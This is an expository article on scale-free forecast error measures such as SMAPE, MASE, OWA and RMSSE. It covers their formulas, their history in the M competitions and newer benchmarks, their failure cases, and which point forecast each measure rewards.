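# Scale-free forecast error measures (SMAPE and MASE) and the costs of real decisions

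## What a forecasting benchmark measures and why it removes scale

A time series is a sequence of measurements over time, such as a shop's daily sales or a country's quarterly output. Forecasting methods predict a series' future values from its past ones, sometimes with other information such as prices or holidays. To compare methods, researchers build benchmarks, which are fixed collections of series, often thousands of them, on which every method has to forecast the same values. Because the series have different units and sizes, ranking the methods requires a formula that combines errors in litres, dollars and megawatts into one number per method. Two formulas are widely used for this. The symmetric mean absolute percentage error (SMAPE) divides each error by the average size of the forecast and the actual value. The mean absolute scaled error (MASE) divides the errors by those of a very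 simple forecast on the same series' history. Forecasters call both measures scale-free because the units cancel, and multiplying a series and its forecasts by the same positive number doesn't change the score.

People who choose a top-ranked method from a forecasting benchmark usually want to use it for something like stocking a shop or scheduling staff. Errors in those forecasts cost money, and neither SMAPE nor MASE includes those costs.

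### Forecasts, holdouts and errors

The forecast origin is the last value a method may use, and the horizon is the stretch of time after it that the method must predict. A longer horizon makes the problem harder and also changes it. In *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists*, Hewamalage, Ackermann and Bergmeir (2022) note that a one-step-ahead forecast may depend mostly on the latest movements of a series, while 400 steps ahead those movements may be irrelevant and trend and season matter most.

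Evaluators hide the last part of each series, called the holdout, fit the method to the rest, and compare its forecasts with the hidden values. They test on hidden data because a model with enough parameters can fit the past perfectly and still forecast badly. In the textbook section *Evaluating forecast accuracy*, Rob Hyndman and George Athanasopoulos say the holdout is typically about 20% of the series and recommend making it at least as long as the longest forecast horizon of interest. The result from a single holdout depends on what happened in that period, so a December holdout mostly tests forecasts of Christmas sales. A company can repeat the test from successively later origins, which forecasters call rolling-origin evaluation. Competition organisers have mostly used one origin, which makes it easy to keep the test values secret.

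The forecast error is the gap between the value that occurred and the forecast of it. The word does not imply a mistake, because part of almost any series is unpredictable and even the best possible forecast will miss. Authors disagree over which of the two numbers to subtract from the other, but the most common summaries drop the sign anyway. For n errors e₁ to eₙ, the mean absolute error (MAE) and the mean squared error (MSE) are

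MAE = (|e₁| + … + |eₙ|) / n

MSE = (e₁² + … + eₙ²) / n

Squaring gives large errors more weight, which can change which forecast scores better. *Error measures*, a chapter of a demand-forecasting book by Stephan Kolassa and co-authors, gives an example with ten months of demand that alternates between 10 and 12. A flat forecast of 11 misses by 1 every month, so its MAE and MSE are both 1. A forecast that alternates between 9.5 and 11.5 is always half a unit too low, so it scores better on both, with an MAE of 0.5 and an MSE of 0.25. If demand in one month is 20 instead of 10, the flat forecast's MAE rises to 1.8 and its MSE to 9, while the alternating forecast's rise to 1.5 and 11.25. That one month leaves the alternating forecast ahead on absolute error but behind on squared error.

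An error of 1.5 means little without another forecast's error to compare it with. The usual comparison is the naive forecast, which repeats the last observed value over the whole horizon. The seasonal naive forecast repeats the value from one season earlier. In an example from *Low-hanging fruit*, another chapter of the same book, the forecast for next Wednesday is last Wednesday's figure. Both are harder to beat than they look. In a random walk, each value is the previous one plus unpredictable noise, so no method can beat the naive forecast except by luck. Hewamalage and colleagues count stock prices and wind speeds among the real series that come close to this. On seasonal data, the choice between the two forecasts matters a great deal. For quarterly Australian beer production, *Evaluating forecast accuracy* gives an MAE of 57.4 megalitres for the naive forecast and 13.4 for the seasonal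 naive.

All of these are point forecasts, single numbers given as predictions of future values. A point forecast should be a summary, such as the mean or median, of a predictive distribution, which is the set of probabilities the forecaster assigns to every possible value. The mean and median differ when the distribution is lopsided, as it is for a spare part that sells no units in most months and six in a few. A baker who hears "60 loaves tomorrow" cannot tell whether demand for 90 has a one-in-ten or a one-in-a-thousand chance, and if running out is expensive, the number of loaves to bake depends on that chance. Some forecasters also supply a prediction interval, a range that should contain the outcome with a stated probability such as 95%.

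### The problem of scale

Consider a hardware shop that sells about 10 padlocks and about 10,000 screws a day, and two models that forecast both. Suppose that these are their absolute errors on a typical day:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Padlocks | 5 | 1 |
| Screws | 500 | 520 |
| Average error, counting screws singly | 252.5 | 260.5 |
| Average error, counting screws in boxes of 1,000 | 2.75 | 0.76 |
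| Average error as a percentage of sales | 27.5% | 7.6% |

Model A misses padlock sales by half and still has the lower plain average error, because padlocks make up only 1% of its total error. With squared errors, their share would be 0.01%. If screws were counted in boxes, as a supplier might count them, Model B would win easily with the same forecasts. *Error measures* describes the same problem when MAE is used to choose one algorithm for a whole product range, since the fast sellers decide the result even though the slow ones may matter as much to the business or more. People in one shop could at least argue about the proper unit, but there isn't one for a benchmark that mixes beer in megalitres with share prices.

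*Another look at measures of forecast accuracy* (Hyndman and Koehler, 2006) sorts error measures into four families by how they handle scale, and later authors have largely kept this classification. Scale-dependent measures, such as MAE and MSE, leave the error in the units of the data or their squares. Percentage measures divide each error by the actual value, as the mean absolute percentage error (MAPE) does, or by a combination of the actual value and the forecast, as SMAPE does. Relative measures divide a method's error by the error of a benchmark method, such as the naive forecast, over the same holdout. Scaled measures, of which MASE is the best known, divide the method's error by the average error of the naive forecast on the part of the series before the holdout.

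Dividing forecast errors by different quantities can change which forecast looks better, even in simple cases. *Evaluating forecast accuracy* reports a MAPE of 3.17% and a MASE of 0.94 for the seasonal naive forecast of beer production. For a naive forecast of the Dow Jones share index over 42 days, the MAPE is 1.40% and the MASE 3.32. The index forecast is more than twice as good by MAPE, but the beer forecast is more than three times as good by MASE. The index forecast missed by 54 points on average, which is a small percentage of an index that stood at almost 4,000. But 54 points is over three times the index's average movement in one day, because the index had up to 42 days to move away from the forecast.

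Each way of dividing also fails on some data. A percentage error is infinite when the actual value is zero, and it is meaningless for temperatures in Celsius, because zero is an arbitrary point on that scale. Hyndman and Koehler calculated the measures then in use on three ordinary series, including monthly returns on Walt Disney shares and monthly sales of a lubricant. Zeros and repeated values made so many results infinite or undefined that only MASE, which they proposed in the same paper, was usable on all three. They called it the best available measure. Sixteen years later, Hewamalage and colleagues listed problems with MASE too. For example, its scores are not comparable between datasets with different horizons. They judged it next to impossible to find a way of scaling that suits every kind of series.

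### The M competitions and the newer benchmarks

Much of the evidence comes from the M competitions, which teams led by the forecasting researcher Spyros Makridakis have run since 1982. The first used 1,001 series. M3, in 2000, used 3,003 and included SMAPE among its measures. M4, in 2018, compared 61 methods on 100,000 series, according to *The M4 Competition* (Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos, 2020). It also tested prediction intervals, and its official criterion for ranking point forecasts was OWA, a combination of SMAPE and MASE, according to the University of Nicosia's *M4 competition* page. M5, in 2020, used 42,840 series of Walmart unit sales. Most are intermittent, with many days of no sales, according to the university's *M5 competition* page. M6, which ran from 2022 into 2023, asked for both forecasts and investment positions for 100 shares and exchange-traded funds. It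 was the first M competition to score decisions based on forecasts, according to *The M6 forecasting competition* (Makridakis, Spiliotis and colleagues, 2023).

Newer benchmarks test time-series foundation models, which are large models pretrained on many series and then applied to new ones without further training. GIFT-Eval, which *Zero-shot Forecasting by Simulation Alone* (2026) uses as a test, has 23 datasets from seven domains. It scores point forecasts by dividing a model's MASE on each dataset by that of the seasonal naive forecast, and it does the same with a measure of the whole predictive distribution. *It's TIME* (2026) introduces 50 datasets, split into 98 tasks, and scores them in much the same way. *GIFT-Eval-CTX* (2026), a benchmark for models that can also use contextual information, uses MASE too. This is partly convention, as *Rethinking Multimodal Time-Series Forecasting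 Evaluation* (2026) justifies its choice of MASE by pointing to GIFT-Eval and to the benchmark for Chronos, a family of foundation models. But TSFM-Bench, one of the benchmarks that *Position: State-of-the-Art Claims Require State-of-the-Art Evidence* (2026) re-analyses, uses MAE and MSE as its main measures.

### Three jobs for a loss function

A loss function is a formula that turns a forecast and an outcome into a number, where smaller is better. People use loss functions in three ways. The first is to train a model, which means adjusting its parameters to make the loss on past data as small as possible. The second is to rank models in a benchmark, which is why forecasters devised SMAPE and MASE. The third is to measure what an error costs whoever acts on the forecast. This third kind is called a decision loss, and its unit is often money. The same model may well be trained on squared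 errors, ranked by MASE and then used to decide how many padlocks a shop orders.

A comparison of forecasting methods can be unfair if the methods are trained on different error measures. Hewamalage and colleagues describe papers whose authors train their own method on absolute errors and every rival on squared errors, then compare them all by MAE. This gives the new method an advantage unrelated to its design. Researchers disagree about how much this matters in practice. Kolassa, whom Hewamalage and colleagues cite, argues that if the final measure rewards the median, training should aim at the median too. The literature review in *Learning with the Nash-Sutcliffe loss* (2026) supports this view and includes work showing that the choice of loss matters more when the model's assumptions are wrong. But Hewamalage and colleagues also cite Koutsandreas and colleagues (2021), who found that training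 on one measure and scoring on another made an insignificant difference to accuracy. The two sides may have different data in mind. If high and low outcomes are evenly spread around the centre, the mean and the median coincide, so absolute and squared errors lead to the same forecast. Sales like those in M5 are lopsided, so the choice of loss can change the forecast.

The gap between ranking and cost is the wider one. *Aligning the Evaluation of Probabilistic Predictions with Downstream Value* (2025) starts from the observation that the score used to train a model often differs from the one that drives decisions, so the two rank the same models differently. This can easily happen in the hardware shop. If each padlock of error costs the shop p and each screw of error costs s, Model A's errors cost 5p + 500s a day and Model B's cost p + 520s, so Model B is cheaper whenever p is more than five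 times s. Using a plain average of errors amounts to assuming that p equals s, and using an average of percentages amounts to assuming that p is a thousand times s. The shopkeeper could work out the real ratio from prices and margins, and would probably find that an unsold padlock and a missed sale cost different amounts, so p would need two values.

A more accurate forecast is sometimes no more useful. *Error measures* gives the example of two forecasts, one more accurate than the other, that lead to the same production plan because of logistical constraints. The chapter therefore recommends simulating the steps from forecast to decision, even in simplified form, before spending effort on reducing the error.

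Using one formula for everything is still convenient. A developer can train on the measure that the leaderboard reports, the leaderboard can show a single figure for each model, and a buyer can use that figure as a guide to savings. When SMAPE or MASE is used for all three purposes, the effects on the forecasts and on the people who act on them depend first on what each formula divides by.

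## Calculating SMAPE, MASE and the measures derived from them

SMAPE divides each error by numbers from the holdout, while MASE divides by a number from the history before it. Most of the choices a user makes, and most of the ways the two measures fail, come from that difference. In the formulas below, y is an actual value in the holdout, f is its forecast, and "mean" is the average over the whole holdout.

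### MAPE and the several definitions of SMAPE

The formulas for MAPE and SMAPE, both as percentages, are

MAPE = mean of 100 × |y − f| / |y|

SMAPE = mean of 100 × |y − f| / ((|y| + |f|) / 2)

The SMAPE used in the M4 competition, as Castle, Doornik and Hendry (2019) give it in *Some forecasting principles from the M4 competition*, divides each absolute error by the average of the forecast and the actual value. Suppose a shop forecasts sales of 11 units for each of two days and then sells 13 and 12. The MAPE averages 2/13 and 1/12, which gives 11.9%. The SMAPE divides the same errors by 12 and 11.5, which gives 12.7%.

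Forecasters devised SMAPE because MAPE treats high and low forecasts unequally. According to *Errors on percentage errors*, a post on Rob Hyndman's blog Hyndsight, Scott Armstrong noted in 1985 that MAPE favours forecasts below the actual value, and Makridakis gave an example in 1993. If the actual value is 150 and the forecast is 100, the error is 50/150, or 33%. If the actual value is 100 and the forecast is 150, the error is 50/100, or 50%. For quantities that cannot be negative, a forecast that is too low can be wrong by at most 100%, while one that is too high has no such limit. SMAPE divides the gap by the average of the actual value and the forecast, so it is 50/125, or 40%, in both cases.

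Hyndman admits in the post that he and Anne Koehler got this backwards in 2006, in the paper that introduced MASE. They wrote that MAPE penalizes positive errors more heavily. But they defined an error as the actual value minus the forecast, so positive errors come from forecasts that are too low, which MAPE penalizes less. Hyndman thinks they were probably picturing a forecast that is too high as a positive error. His textbook describes the penalty correctly.

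The cure went through several versions, which differ in how they treat negative numbers and in what they multiply by:

| Version | Multiplier | Absolute error divided by | Possible range | Actual 1, forecast −3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Armstrong (1985), "adjusted MAPE" | 200 | y + f | no limit either way | −400 |
| Flores (1986) | 100 | y + f | no limit either way | −200 |
| Makridakis (1993), "symmetric MAPE" | 200 | the absolute value of y + f | 0 upwards, no limit | 400 |
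| Makridakis and Hibon (2000), the M3 paper | 200 | y + f | no limit either way | −400 |
| Chen and Yang (2004) | 2 | the absolute values of y and f, added | 0 to 2 | 2 |

Several of these authors gave the wrong range for their own formulas. Armstrong gave 0 to 200, Flores gave an upper limit of 100, and the M3 paper gave −200 to 200. If the actual value and the forecast have opposite signs, their sum can be close to zero, and dividing by it can give an arbitrarily large result. Hyndman suspects that Armstrong didn't consider negative data. In Hyndman's account, Chen and Yang were the first to state the range correctly, in an unpublished working paper. He calls their version clearly the most sensible one "if the sMAPE is to be used at all". M4 used it with a multiplier of 200 instead of 2.

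When no actual value or forecast is negative, all the versions of SMAPE agree apart from the multiplier. The M3 data were all positive, but some of the forecasts were not, so the definition matters there. Hyndman could not reproduce the published M3 results with any of the definitions.

The *SMAPE* page in the documentation of PerMetrics, a library of error measures, credits the version with separate absolute values to Armstrong, although according to Hyndman, Armstrong did not use them. The library offers that version both as a percentage with a maximum of 200 and as a plain ratio with a maximum of 2. Anyone comparing SMAPE figures from two papers should first check whether the worst possible score in each is 2, 100 or 200.

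### Which errors SMAPE counts more heavily

SMAPE is symmetric in the sense that swapping the actual value and the forecast leaves it unchanged. Forecasters more often want to know whether a measure gives the same result for forecasts that are too high and too low by the same amount, which MAPE does and SMAPE does not. If the actual value is 100, MAPE is 10% for forecasts of both 110 and 90, but SMAPE is 10/105, or 9.5%, for the high forecast and 10/95, or 10.5%, for the low one. Goodwin and Lawton pointed this out in 1999, and Koehler did so again in 2001.

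SMAPE penalises a forecast that is too low more than one that is too high by the same amount, and the gap grows with the size of the error. If the actual value is 100, a forecast of 200 scores 67 and a forecast of 0 scores 200, although each misses by 100. Castle and colleagues conclude that SMAPE favours over-forecasting.

Hyndman finds the argument over symmetry unhelpful, because whether symmetry matters depends entirely on the problem. A shop that loses more money by running out of stock than by having stock left over might want a heavier penalty on low forecasts. But it would want to base that penalty on its own margins, and SMAPE's penalty depends only on the size of the error relative to sales.

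### Zeros, small values and negative values in SMAPE

Unlike MAPE, SMAPE stays finite when the actual value is zero, so forecasters often recommend it for intermittent series. But on a day without sales, the score doesn't depend on the size of the forecast. The absolute error equals the forecast, and the average of actual and forecast is half of it, so the ratio is 2 for any positive forecast. Forecasts of 1 and 1,000 both score 200%. Kolassa (2026) lists this among the measure's defects in *The Symmetric Mean Absolute Percentage Error*.

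If the forecast is zero as well, the formula gives 0/0 and the user has to decide how to score the day. The scoring code for M4 data in Hugging Face's *m4 summary* replaces a zero denominator with 1, so the day counts as a perfect forecast. Others might leave such days out. This choice can affect the SMAPE more than the forecasting method does. If a product sells on only three of ten days and the forecast is always zero, the three days with sales score 200 each. The SMAPE is then 60 if the other seven days count as perfect and 200 if they are left out.

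Values close to zero cause similar problems without producing an error message. Hewamalage and colleagues regularly see papers that apply MAPE to series with values between −1 and 1, because the researchers consider it a general-purpose measure. With an actual value of 0.01 and a forecast of 0.06, the percentage error is 500 and the SMAPE is 143, even if a difference of 0.05 is trivial in that series. Negative values make things worse, because the M4 version of SMAPE is 200 whenever the actual value and the forecast have opposite signs, whether they are 0.01 and −0.01 or 5 and −100.

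Foresight, the International Institute of Forecasters' journal for practitioners, ran a special feature on SMAPE in 2025. Hyndman (2025) retold the measure's history in *Errors on Percentage Errors*, and Smyl (2025) proposed a modified version, msMAPE, in *Sparse-Proof sMAPE*. Smyl had won the M4 forecasting competition, where SMAPE was half of the criterion. He designed msMAPE to handle both large values and intermittent series, provided that no actual value or forecast is negative.

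Any repair of this kind has to keep the denominator from approaching zero, and doing so can remove the scale-freeness that made the measure attractive. The simplest way is to set a minimum for the denominator. With a minimum of 1, a forecast of 0.1 units on a day without sales scores 10 instead of 200, which seems fair. But if the shop counts its sales in thousands, the same forecast becomes 0.0001 and scores 0.01. The minimum has units, so the measure is no longer scale-free unless the minimum is calculated from the series.

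Kolassa (2025), in *Know Your Errors!*, commented on Smyl's proposal and called for simulations of how any error measure behaves in a variety of situations. By 2026 he had taken a firmer view of SMAPE, calling it "either unnecessary or dangerous" and advising forecasters not to use it. One of his reasons is that a forecast of zero scores best on sufficiently intermittent series but is typically useless. His position is hard to fault on sparse data. On series that stay far above zero, the choice between MAPE and SMAPE matters less because they give nearly the same number for small errors, but SMAPE then also offers little benefit.

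### MASE and the history behind it

In *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy*, Hyndman and Koehler recommended that scaled errors such as MASE become the standard. For a history of n values, x₁ to xₙ, the calculation is

scale = (|x₂ − x₁| + |x₃ − x₂| + … + |xₙ − xₙ₋₁|) / (n − 1)

MASE = MAE over the holdout / scale

Each change in the history is the error of a one-step naive forecast. Suppose the shop's sales before the two forecast days were 8, 10, 9, 12 and 11. The absolute changes are 2, 1, 3 and 1, which average 1.75. The forecasts of 11 missed the actual values of 13 and 12 by 2 and 1, so the MAE is 1.5 and the MASE is 1.5/1.75, or 0.857.

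A MASE below 1 does not prove that a method beat the naive forecast. The method in this example is itself the naive forecast, since it repeats the last value in the history, 11. It scores 0.857 because its errors in the holdout were smaller on average than its one-step errors in the history.

Hyndman and Koehler took the scale from the history because dividing by the naive forecast's errors in the holdout creates problems. Dividing each error by the naive error on the same day produces enormous ratios whenever the naive forecast is almost right, and the distribution of these ratios has infinite variance. Dividing one method's average error by the naive forecast's average error is safer but requires several forecasts of the same series, whereas a scale from the history makes it possible to score even a single forecast.

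The two measures also respond differently when someone changes the units or the zero point of the data. The table applies both to the shop's figures:

| | MAPE | SMAPE | MASE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original data and forecasts | 11.9 | 12.7 | 0.857 |
| Everything multiplied by 1,000 | 11.9 | 12.7 | 0.857 |
| 100 added to everything | 1.3 | 1.3 | 0.857 |

Adding 100 to every observation and forecast leaves the errors and past changes the same, so MASE does not change, while the percentage measures fall by about nine tenths. Castle and colleagues show that if a series fluctuates unpredictably around a fixed mean, the SMAPE of the one-step naive forecast is about 113 times the standard deviation divided by the mean. Doubling the mean without changing the fluctuations therefore halves the SMAPE.

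Which behaviour is better depends on whether the data have a meaningful zero. A temperature forecast of 12°C on a day that reached 10°C has a SMAPE of 18.2, but the same forecast in kelvin has a SMAPE of 0.7, so MASE is the only sensible choice of the two for temperatures. Sales do have a meaningful zero, and a shopkeeper could reasonably consider a miss of 2 on sales of 12 worse than a miss of 2 on sales of 112.

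### The choice of lag

For seasonal series, many users take the scale from the seasonal naive forecast instead. If a season has m steps, the scale becomes

seasonal scale = (|xₘ₊₁ − x₁| + … + |xₙ − xₙ₋ₘ|) / (n − m)

The lag m can change MASE by a factor of ten or more. Suppose quarterly sales are 20, 40, 30 and 60 in one year and 22, 42, 32 and 62 in the next. The average absolute change is 22.6 from one quarter to the next, but only 2 from the same quarter a year earlier. A method that misses by 3 units on average has a MASE of 0.13 with a lag of 1 and 1.5 with a lag of 4.

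M4 used the seasonal version, with lags of 4 for quarterly data, 12 for monthly data and 24 for hourly data. It used a lag of 1 for weekly and daily data, even though weekly series can have a yearly pattern and daily series a weekly one. Castle and colleagues, who competed in M4, learned these lags only after it ended. *A Note on the Robustness of Performance of Methods and Rankings* (Egrioglu and Fildes, 2020) could still cause confusion, because it discusses M4's results but gives the formula with a lag of 1 among the common competition measures.

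A paper's choice of lag can make its MASEs look much better than earlier results, even when the choice follows a good convention. *The Complexity Router* (Soni, Guduguntla and Das, 2026), which investigates when a foundation model is worth the extra computation, scales M4's daily series by a lag of 7. Its four models had average MASEs between 1.21 and 1.77. Egrioglu and Fildes report median MASEs between 1.65 and 2.51 for M4's ten best entries on the same 4,227 series. Much of this gap probably comes from the lag. In a random walk with normally distributed steps, the average absolute change over seven days is √7, or about 2.6, times the average over one day. The same forecasts therefore have a MASE about 2.6 times lower with a lag of 7 than with a lag of 1. M4's series are not exact random walks, but Castle and colleagues found them very persistent at every frequency. Soni and colleagues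 warn that the two sets of figures are not comparable.

### How much history, and what kind

The user also has to decide which part of the history to use for scaling. If all of it is used, the result can depend on when the record began. Castle and colleagues found that the expected MASE of a one-step naive forecast is about 1 if the series fluctuates around a fixed level, or if its changes keep the same typical size. If the series grows by a roughly constant percentage, the MASE increases approximately in proportion to the length of the history, because the early changes were small. For a series that grows by exactly 3% a year, the naive forecast of next year's value has a MASE of 1.34 when the history contains 20 annual changes and 3.16 when it contains 100. Its SMAPE is 2.96 in both cases. Dividing by the average level of the series doesn't avoid the problem, and Hewamalage and colleagues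 criticise papers that treat this division as a general remedy for scale even when there is a strong trend.

Short histories make the scale noisy. Ebrahim and El-Kotory (2026), in *Foundation or Formula*, compared Google's foundation model TimesFM-3 with classical methods on simulated series, and measured how much the scale varied between histories from the same process. With 24 monthly observations and a lag of 12, the scale rests on only 12 differences. In one seasonal process, the scale's standard deviation was 33% of its mean with 24 observations and 9% with 200. If one history has a scale a third below the mean and another has a scale a third above it, the same forecast errors give twice the MASE on the history with the smaller scale.

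More data did not help in a second seasonal process, where the figure stayed between 34% and 44% at every length from 24 to 200 observations. The noise matters less when two methods are compared on one series, since both have the same divisor. Ebrahim and El-Kotory therefore based their tests on paired comparisons and warned that the absolute MASE levels for these processes are imprecise.

The scale is zero when the history never changes, as with a regulated price that has never moved or a spare part that nobody has ordered yet. With a seasonal lag, it is also zero when every season repeats the last one exactly, even if the values vary within the season. The MASE is then infinite, or 0/0 if the forecasts are perfect. Castle and colleagues set it to zero in the infinite case, which keeps the average finite but gives an imperfect forecast the best possible score. Leaving the series out would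 be more neutral, though the benchmark would then have fewer series than stated.

Nearly constant histories are harder to spot because the software gives no warning. If a price has changed once, by 1 dollar, in 51 observations, its scale is 1/50, or 0.02, and a forecast that misses by 2 dollars has a MASE of 100. In a benchmark of 100 series, this series adds 1 to the average MASE.

### OWA, RMSSE and scaled scores for distributions

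SMAPE and MASE can rank methods differently even though, in M4, the correlation between them was about 0.90. M4's official criterion, the overall weighted average (OWA), therefore uses both, each relative to a benchmark called Naive 2:

OWA = ½ × (SMAPE / SMAPE of Naive 2 + MASE / MASE of Naive 2)

Naive 2 is a naive forecast that allows for seasonality. If a statistical test finds a seasonal pattern, the benchmark removes it, repeats the last adjusted value and puts the pattern back. Castle and colleagues found that the test detected seasonality too often because it assumes that neighbouring values are otherwise unrelated, when in most series they are closely related. Naive 2 therefore includes some unnecessary seasonal adjustments.

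According to the organisers' description, which Egrioglu and Fildes quote, SMAPE and MASE are each averaged over all the series, for both the method and Naive 2, before the method's averages are divided by those of Naive 2. If a method has a SMAPE of 12 and a MASE of 1.8 while Naive 2 has 15 and 2.0, the ratios are 0.8 and 0.9, and the OWA is their mean, 0.85. Dividing series by series and then averaging the ratios would generally give a different result.

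For M5, the organisers replaced both measures with the root mean squared scaled error (RMSSE), which Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos (2020) describe in *The M5 Accuracy competition*:

RMSSE = √(MSE over the holdout / mean squared one-step change in the history)

In the shop example, the squared errors are 4 and 1, with a mean of 2.5, and the squared changes are 4, 1, 9 and 1, with a mean of 3.75. The RMSSE is √(2.5/3.75), or 0.816. Like MASE, it does not change when the data are rescaled or shifted by a constant. The organisers wanted forecasts of average sales, so they chose squared errors, because absolute errors favour forecasts near zero on intermittent series.

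The M5 scale also includes only the period after a product's first sale. Many of Walmart's products went on sale after the data began, so their records start with a long run of zeros. If the shop's five days of sales had followed 95 days of zeros, a scale based on all 100 days would have raised the RMSSE from 0.82 to 1.77 with no change in the forecasts. To combine the series, M5 weighted each one by its recent sales in dollars.

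RMSSE can also use different lags. M5 used one-day changes, although shop sales follow weekly patterns, while Ebrahim and El-Kotory use a seasonal lag when the simulated process is seasonal.

The same scales work for forecasts of a whole distribution. M4 evaluated 95% prediction intervals with the mean scaled interval score. For each day, this score takes the width of the interval and, if the actual value falls outside, adds 40 times the distance from that value to the nearer end of the interval. It averages these daily results over the holdout and divides by the MASE scale. An interval from 9 to 14 on both of the shop's days has a width of 5 and contains both actual values, so its score is 5/1.75, or 2.9. If sales on the second day were 15 instead of 12, the score would be 14.3.

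The scaled pinball loss evaluates quantiles, which are values that the outcome should stay below with a stated probability. For a quantile forecast q with probability τ, the charge is

τ × (y − q) if the actual value is above q

(1 − τ) × (q − y) if it is below q

and the user averages the charges and divides by the MASE scale. Suppose the shop states 14 as its 90% quantile for both days. The actual values of 13 and 12 are below it, so the charges are 0.1 and 0.2, and the scaled loss is 0.15/1.75, or 0.086. If it had stated 11, both actual values would have been above the quantile, the charges would have been 1.8 and 0.9, and the scaled loss 0.771. With τ at 0.5 the charge is half the absolute error in either direction, so the scaled pinball loss of a median forecast is exactly half its MASE.

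Users still have to choose the quantiles. *The M5 uncertainty competition* required nine, from 0.005 to 0.995, so it tested forecasts of very unusual days. Ebrahim and El-Kotory also used nine, but spaced them evenly from 0.1 to 0.9 because TimesFM-3 supplies none outside that range. A model that badly underestimates the one-in-200 day would score worse on M5's quantiles but not on the evenly spaced ones, which stop at the one-in-ten day.

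## Finding the forecast that each measure rewards

When a benchmark accepts only point forecasts, a forecaster who knows the whole predictive distribution still has to choose one number, and the best choice depends on the error measure. Suppose that tomorrow's sales are equally likely to be 10, 20 or 40 units. For this distribution, the forecast with the lowest expected error is 23.3 under MSE, 20 under MAE and 10 under MAPE.

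### Announcing the measure or naming the summary

*Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (Gneiting, 2009) simulated 100,000 days of a volatile asset value and compared three forecasters. Each day's value was the square of a normally distributed number with mean zero and a variance that changed from day to day. A statistician knew the process and forecast the true mean of each day's distribution. An optimist forecast 5 every day, and a pessimist forecast 0.05. The table gives their average errors, with a fourth forecaster in the last row. The relative error divides by the forecast instead of the actual value, and a score of 1 in the last two columns means 100%.

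| | Squared error | Absolute error | Percentage error | Relative error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statistician | 5.07 | 0.97 | 258,000 | 0.97 |
| Optimist | 22.73 | 4.35 | 1,396,000 | 0.87 |
| Pessimist | 7.61 | 0.96 | 14,000 | 19.24 |
| Forecaster who adapts to the measure | 5.07 | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.75 |

The pessimist beats the statistician on absolute and percentage errors, and the optimist beats her on relative errors, although neither uses any information about the day. The statistician loses because she reports the mean under every measure, and the distribution is so skewed that its median is only 0.455 times its mean. The fourth forecaster, whom Gneiting calls Mr. Bayes, has the same information as the statistician but chooses his forecast to suit the measure. He reports the mean for squared errors, the median for absolute errors and 2.366 times the mean for relative errors. For percentage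 errors he reports 0.0000000001, because in this simulation a smaller positive forecast always has a lower expected percentage error.

Gneiting concludes that anyone requesting a point forecast should either announce the error measure in advance or name the summary they want, such as the mean or a particular quantile. Announcing the measure lets forecasters choose the best number for it. A requester who names a summary should score forecasts with a measure that is consistent for it, meaning that reporting that summary gives the lowest expected error whatever the distribution. Some summaries have no consistent measure, as Gneiting proves for conditional value-at-risk, a popular measure of financial risk that averages the outcomes in the worst few percent of cases.

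Gneiting suggests that competition organisers who use several measures should let participants submit a different forecast for each, if the measures reward different summaries. Kolassa (2020) also argues that each measure needs its own forecast, in a commentary on M4 titled *Why the "best" point forecast depends on the error or accuracy measure*. M4 accepted one set of point forecasts and scored it on both SMAPE and MASE.

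### From squared, absolute and percentage errors to a best forecast

For squared errors, the result follows from one equation. If the predictive distribution has mean μ, the expected squared error of a forecast f is

expected (y − f)² = variance of y + (μ − f)²

The forecaster cannot change the variance, so the best f is μ.

Raising a forecast by a tiny amount increases the absolute error by that amount if the outcome is below the forecast and reduces it by that amount if the outcome is above. Raising the forecast therefore lowers the expected error as long as more than half the probability lies above it, so the best forecast is the median. The same holds for MASE, because its scale comes from past data, which the forecaster cannot change. The pinball loss weights errors in the two directions differently, which makes some other quantile the best forecast.

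RMSSE, the measure used in M5, averages squared errors and then takes the square root, so the best forecast depends on the length of the holdout. With a holdout of one day, the root cancels the square, so the score is an absolute error and the median is best. Over several weeks, the squared errors average out before the root, so the best forecast is much closer to the mean.

MAPE divides each absolute error by the actual value y, which gives each outcome a weight of 1/y. The balancing argument still works, but with the weighted probabilities. When sales are equally likely to be 10, 20 or 40, the weights are 1/10, 1/20 and 1/40, or 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7 of the total. The lowest outcome, 10, has more than half of the weight, so it is the best forecast. In general, the best forecast under MAPE is the median of the distribution after multiplying each probability by 1/y and rescaling the results to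 add up to one. Gneiting calls this the (−1)-median.

This follows from a more general theorem in Gneiting's paper. If you multiply an error measure by a weight that depends only on the outcome, the best forecast is still the same summary, but of the reweighted distribution. The theorem doesn't cover SMAPE, because SMAPE's divisor also contains the forecast.

The table gives the best forecasts for two distributions. In one, sales are equally likely to be anywhere between 10 and 50. The other is the Gamma(2,1) distribution, which is lopsided and covers positive values. It describes, for example, the total of two independent waiting times that each average one hour. Kolassa worked out the best Gamma forecasts under MSE, MAE and MAPE.

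| | Uniform from 10 to 50 | Gamma(2,1) |
|---|---|---|
| MSE | 30 | 2 |
| MAE and MASE | 30 | 1.678 |
| SMAPE | about 30.5 | about 1.74 |
| MAPE | 22.4 | 0.693 |

Each MAPE value is the median of the distribution after weighting its density by 1/y. For the uniform distribution, that median is the square root of 10 × 50. The gamma density is proportional to y × e^(−y), so multiplying it by 1/y leaves e^(−y), which has a median of ln 2, or 0.693.

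In the uniform case, a forecast of 30 has an expected MAPE of 44.1% and a forecast of 22.4 has one of 38.2%. A forecaster can therefore improve the score by six percentage points by cutting the forecast by a quarter, without learning anything about sales. The lower forecast is too low 69% of the time, and in the gamma case the best forecast under MAPE is too low 85% of the time. *A better measure of relative prediction accuracy for model selection* points out that MAPE also systematically selects methods that predict too low when analysts use it to choose between methods. This is a practical problem because percentage errors were the most common measure in three business surveys from 1995 to 2007 that Gneiting summarises, used by 44% to 52% of respondents.

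### SMAPE as a function of the ratio

Ivan Svetunkov, a forecasting researcher, has called SMAPE "a complete mystery" when it comes to the statistic that minimises it, in Modern Forecasting's *Are you sure you're precise?* For positive values, one identity explains much of its behaviour:

200 × |y − f| / (y + f) = 200 × tanh(½ × |ln(y/f)|)

The hyperbolic tangent, tanh, rises from 0 in almost a straight line and then levels off at 1. When y is larger than f, the identity follows from writing y/f as e^d and dividing the top and bottom of the left-hand fraction by f, which gives (e^d − 1)/(e^d + 1), or tanh(d/2). Swapping y and f gives the other case.

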